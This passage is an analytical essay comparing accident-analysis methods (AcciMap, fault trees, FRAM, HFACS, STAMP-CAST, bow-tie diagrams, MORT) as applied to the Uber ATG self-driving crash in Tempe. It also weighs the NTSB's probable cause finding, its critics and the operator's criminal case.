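Stanton made eight analyses of the Tempe crash, including the STAMP-CAST diagram. He used the same preliminary evidence for all of them, so any differences come from the methods or from how he applied them. Other researchers have since applied their own methods to the NTSB's final report.

All eight of Stanton's analyses include the decision to switch off City Safety, but they all merge City Safety with the ADS's own emergency braking. A full CAST analysis might have exposed this error, because the analyst has to draw every controller separately, including each system that can apply the brakes, and ask what each one can command.

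### What four of the methods found

AcciMap comes from Rasmussen, the Danish researcher whose framework also influenced STAMP. The analyst lists the parties at each level of the system, from the road up to international bodies, then writes down their decisions and failures and draws arrows between them. In Stanton's account of the map, the permit dispute in California leads to the Arizona governor's invitation, then to a test programme with one driver working eight-hour shifts. His STAMP-CAST diagram records only that Arizona had no testing regulations, while the AcciMap also shows how Uber came to be testing there.

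Stanton notes that AcciMap highlights decisions rather than the factors that influenced them, and that it does not specifically identify cognitive factors. For example, the map shows that engineers disabled City Safety, but not what they expected to stop the car instead. His practical recommendations from the map include dual controls, so that either of two drivers could take over, and putting phones in the glovebox before the car moves. Like ATG's phone ban, the glovebox rule would have needed someone to check that operators followed it.

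**Fault tree analysis** starts with the loss and works down through logic gates. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate means all of them are needed. The analyst then finds the cut sets, which are the combinations of basic events sufficient to cause the loss.

Stanton used only AND gates in his fault tree because he was describing something that had already happened. The tree has three branches: Herzberg crossed at an inappropriate place, the emergency braking did not activate, and the driver intervened too late. With no OR gates, its ten basic events form a single cut set. Read literally, the tree implies that Herzberg would have lived if she had been sober, if the sign had been lit or if the operator had not been alone. In the text, Stanton claims only that such factors were probably involved. His is the only one of the eight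 analyses that leaves out how the software classified Herzberg, and it includes nothing above the level of the company.

**FRAM**, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, starts from the idea that people and machines always vary in how they perform, and that ordinary variations can combine into an accident. The analyst divides the activity into functions and describes each by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls. Stanton identified 13 functions and found that seven were off normal:

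- Herzberg did not read the sign, find a safe place to cross or check for traffic.
- The automation had trouble classifying her and did not warn the driver.
- The driver did not monitor the road adequately.
- Neither the automation nor the driver controlled the car in time.

FRAM's concept of variability poorly describes some of what happened in this crash. According to the preliminary report, the software was not designed to alert the operator, so it worked as designed when it gave no alert. CAST handles this better because it recognizes that a controller can follow its rules exactly and still give an unsafe command, which leads the analyst to examine the rules. According to Stanton, FRAM also does not consider government and regulators.

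**HFACS**, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme, came from aviation and sorts failures into fixed categories at four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision and the organisation. Of the 12 failures Stanton identified with it, only four clearly match any of the 14 flaws in his STAMP-CAST diagram: the misleading median, the disabling of City Safety, the misclassification and Herzberg's crossing. Two more correspond less directly. HFACS lists the phone where STAMP-CAST lists Uber's weak training, and Herzberg's intoxication where STAMP-CAST lists the police's failure to arrest her.

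The same person made the HFACS and STAMP-CAST analyses from the same documents, but each omits something important. Half of the failures in the HFACS analysis have no counterpart in the STAMP-CAST diagram. Three of those concern the operator: she had too much to do, her tasks conflicted, and she lost awareness of the road. The diagram covers Volvo, standards bodies and governments, which the basic version of HFACS leaves out.

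Stanton also went beyond the evidence when he used the HFACS label "routine" violation for watching the show, because he had allegations about only one trip. The NTSB later counted 18 operators caught breaking the phone rule, which makes the label more plausible for ATG as a whole but does not establish what this operator usually did.

### How the methods scored

Stanton rated the methods with two other human factors researchers, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker. They found that only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level of the system, from equipment to government policy. They then checked the methods against seven principles of accident causation, such as multiple actors, interacting factors and poor feedback between levels. AcciMap met six, more than any other method. The exception was the gradual migration of a system from safe to unsafe under pressure.

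The table gives some of the other ratings for AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and the three other methods described above.

| Criterion | AcciMap | Fault tree | FRAM | HFACS | STAMP-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Evidence of validity | Medium | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Complexity | Low | Medium | High | Low | High |
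| Reliance on subject experts | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Suitability for road crashes | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Ease of use | High | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Time needed | Low | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Training needed | Low | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Evidence of practical impact | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Stanton recommended AcciMap, together with its map of actors. This was a sensible choice for his purpose, because AcciMap is quick to learn and apply, and the RAC Foundation's project was going to analyse many collisions using data from several police areas. Speed matters much less in an investigation like the one in Tempe, which spent twenty months on one death.

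The ratings are weaker evidence about which method explains a crash best. The seven principles come from Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, and Stanton says it is perhaps no surprise that AcciMap did well on them. The raters judged each method's coverage of the system by what it typically analyses and explicitly guides an analyst to examine, so the Tempe analyses did not determine the coverage ratings. Stanton published one rating for each criterion rather than the three raters' separate scores, so readers cannot see where the raters disagreed.

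Stanton helped to develop EAST, a method that maps tasks, information and people as networks. The raters scored it low for both practical impact and suitability for road crashes, so there is no sign that he favoured his own work.

No method received credit for all seven principles. The rating most likely to change is CAST's on migration, the principle that AcciMap missed. The *CAST Handbook*, published later in 2019, includes change over time in the fourth step, so a rater using it could reasonably credit CAST with that principle.

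### Whether analysts agree

A method is reliable if different analysts, or the same analyst on different days, reach similar results. In 2019 the raters gave AcciMap "medium" for evidence of reliability and validity. That rating looks generous because *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), which all three raters co-wrote, reported a lack of formal research on the reliability and validity of systems-based methods.

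*Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017) compared four existing analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. This is a natural way to test the methods' reliability, but with only two analyses per method, one unusually thorough team could make its method look unreliable. Differences may also reflect the documents each team had.

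*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) describes a more controlled comparison of AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and a newer method, AcciNet. The researchers assessed agreement between analysts and within each analyst's own work. They report a total of 180 hours, which helps explain why such tests are rare. They used signal detection theory, a framework for scoring yes-or-no judgements. A factor is a hit if it appears in both the analyst's list and a reference list, a false alarm if only the analyst names it, and a miss if it appears only in the reference list.

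Percent agreement can overstate how similar two analyses are, because it counts the causes that both analysts rejected. Suppose, for illustration, that two analysts each pick 12 causes from 40 candidates and have eight in common. They agree on 32 of the 40, or 80 percent, but 24 of those are causes that neither picked. They share only half of the 16 causes that at least one of them picked, and if they had picked at random, they would have shared three or four on average.

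Validity is harder to test than reliability. Hulme and colleagues tested how well the methods' results matched an external criterion. A high score shows agreement with that criterion, which for a complex accident is usually someone's judgement.

Two teams drew bow-tie diagrams of the Tempe crash, which allows a rough comparison. A bow-tie diagram places an unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could lead to it on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers in between. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) based theirs on the NTSB's final report.

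| | Stanton | Ryan Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Central event | Failure to detect the pedestrian | Pedestrian in the car's path |
| Threats | Six, including drugs, the unlit street and the driver's phone | One: a pedestrian crossing a major road |
| Uber's object detection | A means of recovery after the central event | A barrier before it |
| City Safety being off | Both a threat and a failed recovery | A failed barrier after the central event |

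The two diagrams agree on many facts but very little on structure. Some of the difference comes from later evidence, since Stanton could not have included the suppressed warnings. But Ryan Conmy and colleagues also chose a different central event, which the later evidence did not require, and that choice determines where everything else goes. Even Stanton's analyses differ on details. In his EAST analysis, the driver did not adequately monitor the car's behaviour, but Stanton does not include this among the failures he describes under FRAM.

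### Who was responsible for what

Ryan Conmy and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary safety analysis identifies everyone whose work affects safety. They chose the bow-tie method because it can show who is responsible for each barrier. Most of the barriers in their diagram belonged to ATG, although only the operator faced prosecution. They caution that counting barriers doesn't measure how much anyone contributed to the crash.

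The bow-tie diagram left out the regulators and the company directors who pressed for results, and the second operator, whom ATG had removed, was only implicit. The diagram also had no barrier for regulatory review, because analysts do not usually draw barriers that never existed. A CAST analyst starts with the constraints and asks who should have enforced them, and so will find a missing review that an analyst listing existing safeguards may overlook.

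They therefore made a table of 17 of the NTSB's findings, recording for each who was involved, what legal duties and good-practice guidance applied, and whether the finding was causal. They marked 11 as causal:

| Party | Causal findings | Legal duty listed |
|---|---|---|
| ATG | 6 | None known |
| Regulators and lawmakers | 3 | Not available |
| Operator | 1 | Potentially |
| Herzberg | 1 | Yes |

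Only the two people at the scene had even a potential legal duty attached to a causal finding, which helps explain how responsibility could fall on the operator when most of the causal findings concerned organisations. ATG may still have had legal duties, because the table covers only those that the NTSB listed or that legal action had highlighted.

The table's entry for monitoring the operator's attention looks wrong. It lists no relevant guidance, but SAE's 2015 guidelines for testing prototypes covered the oversight of operators.

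In *What's my role?* (2024), the York researchers turned this approach into a notation. Its basic statement is that an actor is responsible for an occurrence. An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, action or omission. Arrows show what kind of responsibility is involved:

- *Role* responsibility covers the duties of a job.
- *Causal* responsibility means contributing to the outcome.
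- *Legal* responsibility includes liability to punishment or compensation.
- *Moral* responsibility concerns whether somebody deserves praise or blame.

Other arrows show who is subordinate to whom and who uses which resources, such as a collision warning. The analyst then tests each occurrence with prompts such as "insufficient", "late", "missing", "overloaded" and "misassigned".

The researchers drew two diagrams of the Tempe crash. The first shows duties before the crash, when the ADS's role was to warn of a collision and the operator's was to watch for one. In the second, the warning is late, the monitoring is insufficient, and some of the role arrows become causal or moral ones. The late warning links the ADS causally to the crash, but the ADS can't be blamed because it has no moral agency. The operator is morally accountable and criminally liable for endangerment, the charge to which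 she pleaded guilty. The researchers argue that ATG's poor risk assessment and the late warning increased the burden of risk on her.

The researchers did not label any duty in Tempe as unassigned. The nearest cases are safety culture and state and federal oversight. The researchers treat safety culture as a collective obligation with no named person responsible, and a duty shared by everyone at a company can easily go unchecked. They list the duties of state and federal oversight as "not available".

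The second diagram assigns ATG moral responsibility for its weak safety culture but only causal responsibility for its poor risk assessment. The researchers, relying partly on Macrae's study, reasoned that pressure to deliver may have made the poor assessment not fully voluntary. That seems too lenient, because some of the pressure came from managers. Pressure may excuse an engineer, but a diagram that shows ATG as a single actor cannot distinguish the people who applied it from those who were under it. The researchers used one actor because public documents do not name individuals, but the NTSB's record identifies roles, including supervisors and a head of operations who was also the safety manager. A CAST analyst would draw these as separate controllers.

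### The management oversight tree

*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) applies another older method to the NTSB's final report. Appicharla, a systems engineer, wrote the paper for a 2024 conference of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), which published it in July 2026.

The Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), which dates from 1973, is a ready-made fault tree covering the whole of an organisation's safety work. The analyst goes through its branches and marks inadequate items "less than adequate". The branches prompt questions about management that the analyst might otherwise forget. Appicharla combined MORT with Rasmussen's framework, psychological research on biases in judgement, and James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line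 up.

He worked through four main groups of factors and made 14 observations:

- *The source of harm:* the operator did not watch the road, and ATG had removed the second operator.
- *The person exposed to it:* Herzberg crossed where she did not have the right of way.
- *Barriers and controls:* ATG's test plan lacked redundant safety systems, such as collision warning and automatic braking.
- *Management systems:* federal guidance relied on companies assessing themselves, and the states had no common standard.

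Much of this agrees with the NTSB, but Appicharla goes further in several respects. His most useful criticism is that the NTSB did not investigate the machine-learning software that produced the wrong labels. Its report does not state whether gaps in the training data caused them or why the classification kept changing. He adds that the board did not ask ATG for this information, though a published report is weak evidence of what investigators never requested. The information would help other developers, but it matters less for preventing a repeat of the Tempe crash, where the more basic fault was that the system erased the tracking history.

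His formal description of the hazard also fits this crash poorly. He defines the hazardous event as being on a collision course with an object that the ADS has not detected, after which adequate braking prevents an accident and inadequate braking leads to one. But the ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. His definition leads the analyst to the sensors and the classifier, whereas defining the hazard as unsafe distance would also cover an object that the software detects and then misjudges.

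Appicharla also departs from the NTSB by using biases to explain decisions. He attributes automation complacency to a mental shortcut based on similarity and concludes that policymakers and ATG's outside safety reviewers suffered from omission bias, the tendency to overlook relevant factors. He interviewed none of these people, and inferring a bias from a decision that turned out badly risks the hindsight that CAST tries to avoid. It also explains little without evidence of what the person knew at the time. Appicharla recognises the danger of hindsight but thinks Leveson overemphasises it.

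He also claims that ATG did not prepare two standard engineering documents, one describing how the organisation would run its operation and the other how people would use the system. Preparing them could have made ATG state explicitly how much it depended on the operator. But his only cited source for this claim is the international standard that defines the documents, which cannot show whether ATG wrote them.

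Finally, Appicharla concludes that the NTSB's recommendations do not address the risks that arise from people, organisations and technology working together. This is hard to accept, since the recommendations deal with company management and government oversight. He also writes that the recommendations implicitly used Rasmussen's framework, which was designed for such risks. His criticism would be more convincing if it were limited to machine learning, which none of the six recommendations specifically addresses.

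## The NTSB's probable cause compared with a system-theoretic account

Most arguments about the NTSB's report concern its statement of probable cause, three sentences near the end. CAST has no equivalent, because it does not rank causes. The board's findings and recommendations resemble a CAST analysis much more closely than the statement does.

### What the board decided

The NTSB divided the causes of the crash into three groups:

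1. *Probable cause.* The operator failed to monitor the road and the ADS because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip.
2. *Contributing factors at ATG.* The company had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, oversaw its operators ineffectively and lacked adequate ways to deal with their automation complacency. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
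3. *Further contributing factors.* Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

The board's 19 findings have a different emphasis. Eleven concern ATG, three concern regulators, and two concern the operator's inattention. One covers Herzberg's crossing, and the other two rule out explanations such as fatigue, a mechanical defect or a slow emergency response. The board named two main safety issues, ATG's safety culture and the lack of risk management requirements for testing. It sent all six of its recommendations to organisations.

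In the NTSB's findings, the causal sequence starts with ATG's safety culture, which allowed poor oversight. The poor oversight contributed to the operator's long distraction, which kept her from detecting Herzberg in time. The probable cause statement lists the last of these steps first. People who read only the NTSB's web page about the crash won't see this difference, because its "What We Found" section contains the statement but none of the 19 findings.

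The board's wording also varies in strength. It wrote that ATG's poor oversight and its neglect of complacency "contributed" to the crash, but only that switching off City Safety and barring the system from braking to soften an impact increased the risks of testing. Yet elsewhere in the report it accepted that some of ATG's later technical changes could have directly affected the outcome. The probable cause statement is firmer about Herzberg's role than the findings are. Her blood test strongly indicated impairment by methamphetamine, but the board found only that drug use had "possibly" led to her unsafe crossing. Investigators could not tell whether she missed the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake for her.

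Landsberg, the vice chairman, filed a concurring statement six days after the vote, and the board printed it with the report. He refused to call the crash an accident, because everything about it was predictable except the time and place. He agreed with the result and criticised the operator, Herzberg and ATG, but he also criticised NHTSA, which the probable cause leaves out, for failing to lead the states. To show that Herzberg had taken a known risk, he cited figures that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 percent between intersections. The same figures show that ATG should have expected its cars to meet pedestrians between intersections at night.

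### Comparison by level

The last column below applies CAST's questions to the NTSB's facts. Stanton's published diagram contains a few of its entries, such as the missing warning and the misleading median.

| Level | Probable cause statement | Findings | Recommendations | CAST's questions applied to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Not named | Could not classify Herzberg or predict her path; did not brake hard to soften an impact | None on its design | Erased her earlier positions; gave no alert during action suppression |
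| City Safety and Volvo | Not named | Switching it off removed a layer of redundancy | None | Two controllers shared the brakes; what did Volvo think would replace City Safety? |
| Operator | Probable cause | Probably had time to avoid or soften the crash if attentive; distraction was a typical effect of complacency | Government reviews should cover operators' attention | What did she expect the car to do, and did she expect anyone to notice her phone? |
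| ATG's supervisors and managers | Three contributing factors | Rarely checked video; removed the second operator; inadequate safety culture | Finish the safety management system | What did managers believe, and who assessed their decisions together? |
| Arizona | Transport department's insufficient oversight | State had no safety-focused approval process and did not create one after the crash | Require applications and expert review | Why did the governor's orders ask for no safety information from tests like ATG's? |
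| NHTSA | Not named | Compulsory, evaluated self-assessments could help the states | Require and evaluate them | Who was responsible for a car that a computer drove and an employee supervised? |
| Herzberg and the road | Impaired crossing outside a crosswalk | Unsafe crossing, possibly due to drugs | None | Why did crossing there make sense, given a median that looked like a path? |

The two approaches agree most closely about ATG's oversight of its operators and Arizona's lack of a review. They differ over where in Arizona's government the fault lay. The board named the transport department in its probable cause statement, but the governor's 2015 order did not direct the department to require applications. An analyst using CAST would therefore place the missing control one level higher, with the governor, and then ask whether the department could have acted on its own authority. The board's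 findings and recommendations refer to the state as a whole, which avoids the problem.

Only the CAST column covers Volvo's reasoning, the conflict over the brakes and the design of the median. The NTSB describes the brick path in its factual section but does not mention it in its findings. The city had already replaced the bricks with rocks, which may explain why the board made no recommendations to Tempe.

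The board ranked the causes and also listed what it had investigated and ruled out. None of CAST's five steps requires this, but it is an advantage, because someone reading only a list of weak controls cannot tell whether the analyst ruled out fatigue or never considered it.

### The case against naming the operator first

Green agrees with almost all of the board's analysis and calls its conclusion "astonishing". His argument runs roughly as follows:

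- People are bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails.
- ATG gave the operator exactly that job, alone and on the same loop, without effective countermeasures.
- When circumstances predictably produce a behaviour, they explain it better than any flaw in the person.
- ATG had far more time, knowledge and money to prevent the crash than she did.
- The board had no consistent reason for separating her from the other causes.

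The board accepted the claims about monitoring and about ATG, so anyone defending the ranking has to accept them too.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about circumstances, which is true of a workforce but less clearly true of one person. If, for illustration, one in ten operators will sooner or later watch shows at the wheel, ATG should have expected about 25 of its 254 Tempe operators to do so, and it needed safeguards that could handle this. But nine in ten would not do it, so the job did not force any of them to. ATG's failure to prepare is worse because the behavior was predictable, but that does not show that the operator had no choice.

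Green is clearly right about ATG's opportunity to prevent the crash. He adds that ATG chose an SUV, which is more likely than an ordinary car to kill a pedestrian it hits. The increase in risk ranges from 50 to 340 percent in the studies he cites, and he concedes that a smaller car might have killed Herzberg too.

By the same test, he calls Herzberg's behaviour probably the major cause of her death, because she could see the headlights, had to check only one direction and could have waited as long as she liked. He abandons his own method here. He explains the operator's conduct by her circumstances but Herzberg's by her choices, although the path that led nowhere, the small signs and the drugs were circumstances too. He comes close to making the "fundamental attribution error" he accuses the board of, which is the tendency to blame people's character for what their situation produced.

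Green's best point is that the NTSB stated no rule for ranking the causes. Its report does not define probable cause, so Green infers that the board followed a tradition he traces to Jerome Lederer, an early US aviation safety official. In that tradition, the probable cause is the one closest to the accident, and more remote causes are contributing factors. But Herzberg's crossing and the software's errors were just as close. The board listed her crossing as a contributing factor and did not list the software at all.

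Another possibility is that the board ranked the operator first because she was the one person whose job was to stop the car in an emergency. Herzberg had no such job, and ATG had designed the software to leave emergencies to the operator. The board does not give this reason, though, and choosing a cause because somebody neglected a duty is hard to distinguish from assigning blame, which the board says it does not do.

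Green attributes the ranking to biases in how people reason about causes, but he offers no direct evidence of how the board's members reasoned, so this is speculation. He does cite a review by Holden (2009), which found that the NTSB named a human as the cause in 26 of 27 accidents it investigated. This pattern doesn't show that the human was the wrong choice. He also warns against the often quoted figure that human error is behind 94 percent of road crashes. NHTSA, which published the figure, counted crashes that the driver had the last chance to avoid, and cautioned against reading it as a measure of cause. Landsberg used a similar figure, over 90 percent, in his concurring statement without repeating the caution.

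One of Green's objections is that automation complacency is circular, a mental state inferred from the collision and then used to explain it, but this does not apply to the NTSB's own definition. That definition is about performance, and the board measured the operator's monitoring from the video, which could have shown her watching the road. The definition Green attacks, which refers to "self-satisfaction", comes from a NASA report that the NTSB quotes in a footnote. He also attributes to the NTSB report the remark that 73 successful trips explain her behaviour, which comes from Landsberg's personal statement.

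Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the result that Green complains of. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

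The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea in an important respect. ATG justified the pause before braking by relying on the operator, so every weakness in the software added to what she would be held responsible for. The crash fits less well because Elish is concerned with people who have limited control over the machine, and this operator could have braked at any moment. Her control was limited mainly by what she knew, since the car did not warn her during the pause. The concept describes who tends to be blamed, so whether this operator deserved blame needs a separate argument.

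### Replies to the critics

The simplest defence of the board is that the operator's inattention was necessary to the outcome. The evidence supports this, though it is somewhat uncertain how fast any supervisor would have reacted. Green's position shifts. He writes in his overview that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg, and in his conclusions that "many or most" would have. He ends by claiming that looking away made no difference. That claim is too strong, because even an operator who took three seconds to react after the curve could have roughly halved the impact speed.

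The operator's inattention was necessary for the crash, which makes it a cause but does not rank it above the others. When several safeguards could each prevent a crash, it happens only if all of them fail, so every failure is necessary. Volvo's simulation suggests that City Safety would have prevented the collision or made it much milder, which would make switching it off necessary in the same sense.

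Another reply is that the board also named ATG. This is a fair answer to Green, who writes that the board made the operator the "sole" cause and ignored the rest. The board named three failings at the company and traced them to one source. But Green is also right that many readers will remember only the operator, whom the board named first. News outlets covered the same board meeting differently. AZPM's headline said the safety agency had found that a distracted driver caused the crash, while FreightWaves led with Uber's inadequate safety culture.

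In CAST, people can be accountable for actions that made sense at the time. The analyst records what each controller was responsible for, so a manager whose reasoning is understandable can still have neglected a duty. Defenders of the ranking can object, however, that CAST does not identify which neglected duty mattered most, and a family, an employer or a court may reasonably want to know that.

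A more serious objection is that a systemic account can widen without limit. Stanton's diagram includes the police, who did not arrest Herzberg before the crash. Green adds the choice of an SUV, and someone else could add the streaming service or the city's lighting. One workable limit is to include only those who had the authority to enforce one of the safety constraints and could have known that it was at risk. This rule would exclude the police and keep ATG, Volvo, Arizona and NHTSA. Analysts would still disagree about marginal cases, but their disagreements would be about authority and knowledge. The NTSB avoids the problem by stopping at a single probable cause, but it has no published rule for where to stop either.

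### Control or feedback

Stanton concluded that the failures had to do "mainly with control rather than feedback". Three facts in the final record, which he could not have known, test this conclusion.

The clearest example is the camera footage of the operators, which supervisors rarely watched. This is a feedback failure, but it does not fit Stanton's table, because the table's entries cover information that is absent, late, wrong or lost, and the footage was available and accurate.

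Action suppression involved failures of both control and feedback. The system withheld braking for a second under a decision rule that did not enforce the safety constraint, which Stanton's table classifies as a control failure. Feedback was missing because the designers had not provided for an alert to the operator during that second.

The discarded tracking history does not fit well as either a control failure or a feedback failure. The lidar kept measuring Herzberg's position, so the feedback reached the software, but a rule deleted the history whenever her label changed. Stanton's closest entry is a decision rule that does not enforce the constraint, which would make this a control failure. In Leveson's terms, the damage was to the process model, because the software did not keep the feedback it had received.

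Similarly, ATG's managers apparently still believed that operators were attentive after the 18 phone violations. In both cases, the controller received contrary information but did not correct its process model. Stanton's adapted table has no entry for flawed process models, so his counting method could not have identified this problem.

These facts do not reverse his conclusion, but "mainly control" no longer holds as a summary. The rule against hard braking, the removal of the second operator and Arizona's lack of a permit requirement were all failures of control, and three facts chosen because they concern information cannot show that information failures mattered more. Even so, ATG relied on a single operator for about five months while its own cameras could have shown how badly that was working. Better feedback would not have been enough by itself, because somebody also had to draw the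 right conclusion and restore the second operator.

The board's recommendations also fit a system-theoretic account. Four of the six would have companies submit safety plans to NHTSA or Arizona for evaluation. These would mainly repair the feedback from companies to regulators, and Arizona's permit is the control through which the state could act on it.

### The criminal case

In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote that her office had found no basis for criminal liability on the part of the Uber corporation. Her office had the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had passed it on over a possible conflict of interest. Polk did not explain her reasoning in detail. She advised further work on what a person in the driver's seat would have seen that night, which left the operator's case open. The NTSB published its evidence on ATG's supervision eight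 months after her decision.

In 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only person charged over Herzberg's death. Green's statement in *Death By Uber 1* that Uber escaped all liability is true of criminal liability, but the company had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

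### Why legal cause is a different question

A criminal court decides whether a defendant committed an offence, a question that neither the NTSB nor CAST addresses. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* lists the two usual elements, a wrongful act and a guilty mind, and the prosecution must prove both beyond reasonable doubt. The court does not have to compare the defendant with anyone else, and other people's mistakes do not normally excuse her if her own conduct meets the definition of the offence.

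Causation still matters for some offences. Green explains in *Death By Uber Part 2* that police reconstructed the collision to determine whether it was avoidable, because the operator's distraction would be legally irrelevant if it had made no difference. This matters much more for negligent homicide, which in Arizona means causing a death through a gross departure from reasonable care, than for endangerment, which means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anyone dies. The operator's endangerment conviction therefore did not require a finding that she caused Herzberg's death, let alone that she was its main cause. She pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the streaming records against her account that she was using a work messaging app.

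If the operator sincerely believed the car would stop or warn her, a CAST analyst would trace that belief to her training and her uneventful laps and recommend changing them. The belief could also have been a legal defence, because recklessness in Arizona requires that a person knew of a risk and disregarded it.

Traffic law raises a further difficulty because it assumes a human driver. The NTSB lists an Arizona statute that bans watching television images "while a person is driving", but it did not say whether the operator counted as the driver under that law. The ADS was steering and controlling speed, but she had to be ready to take over at once. Uber had argued in California that its cars needed constant human monitoring, which makes it harder to see her as a passenger.

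Proving a criminal case against a company is harder when its decisions are spread among many people. At ATG, separate decisions disabled City Safety, suppressed braking and cut the crew from two operators to one, and the danger came from their combination. An analyst using CAST looks for such combinations, but a prosecutor usually needs to prove conduct and a state of mind that the law can attribute to the company. A model proposed by legal scholars might suit such cases better. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as making people who create or program an AI system liable as accessories when its offence was a foreseeable result of what they did or failed to do. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, so no criminal court had to consider whether ATG's design decisions would meet that test.
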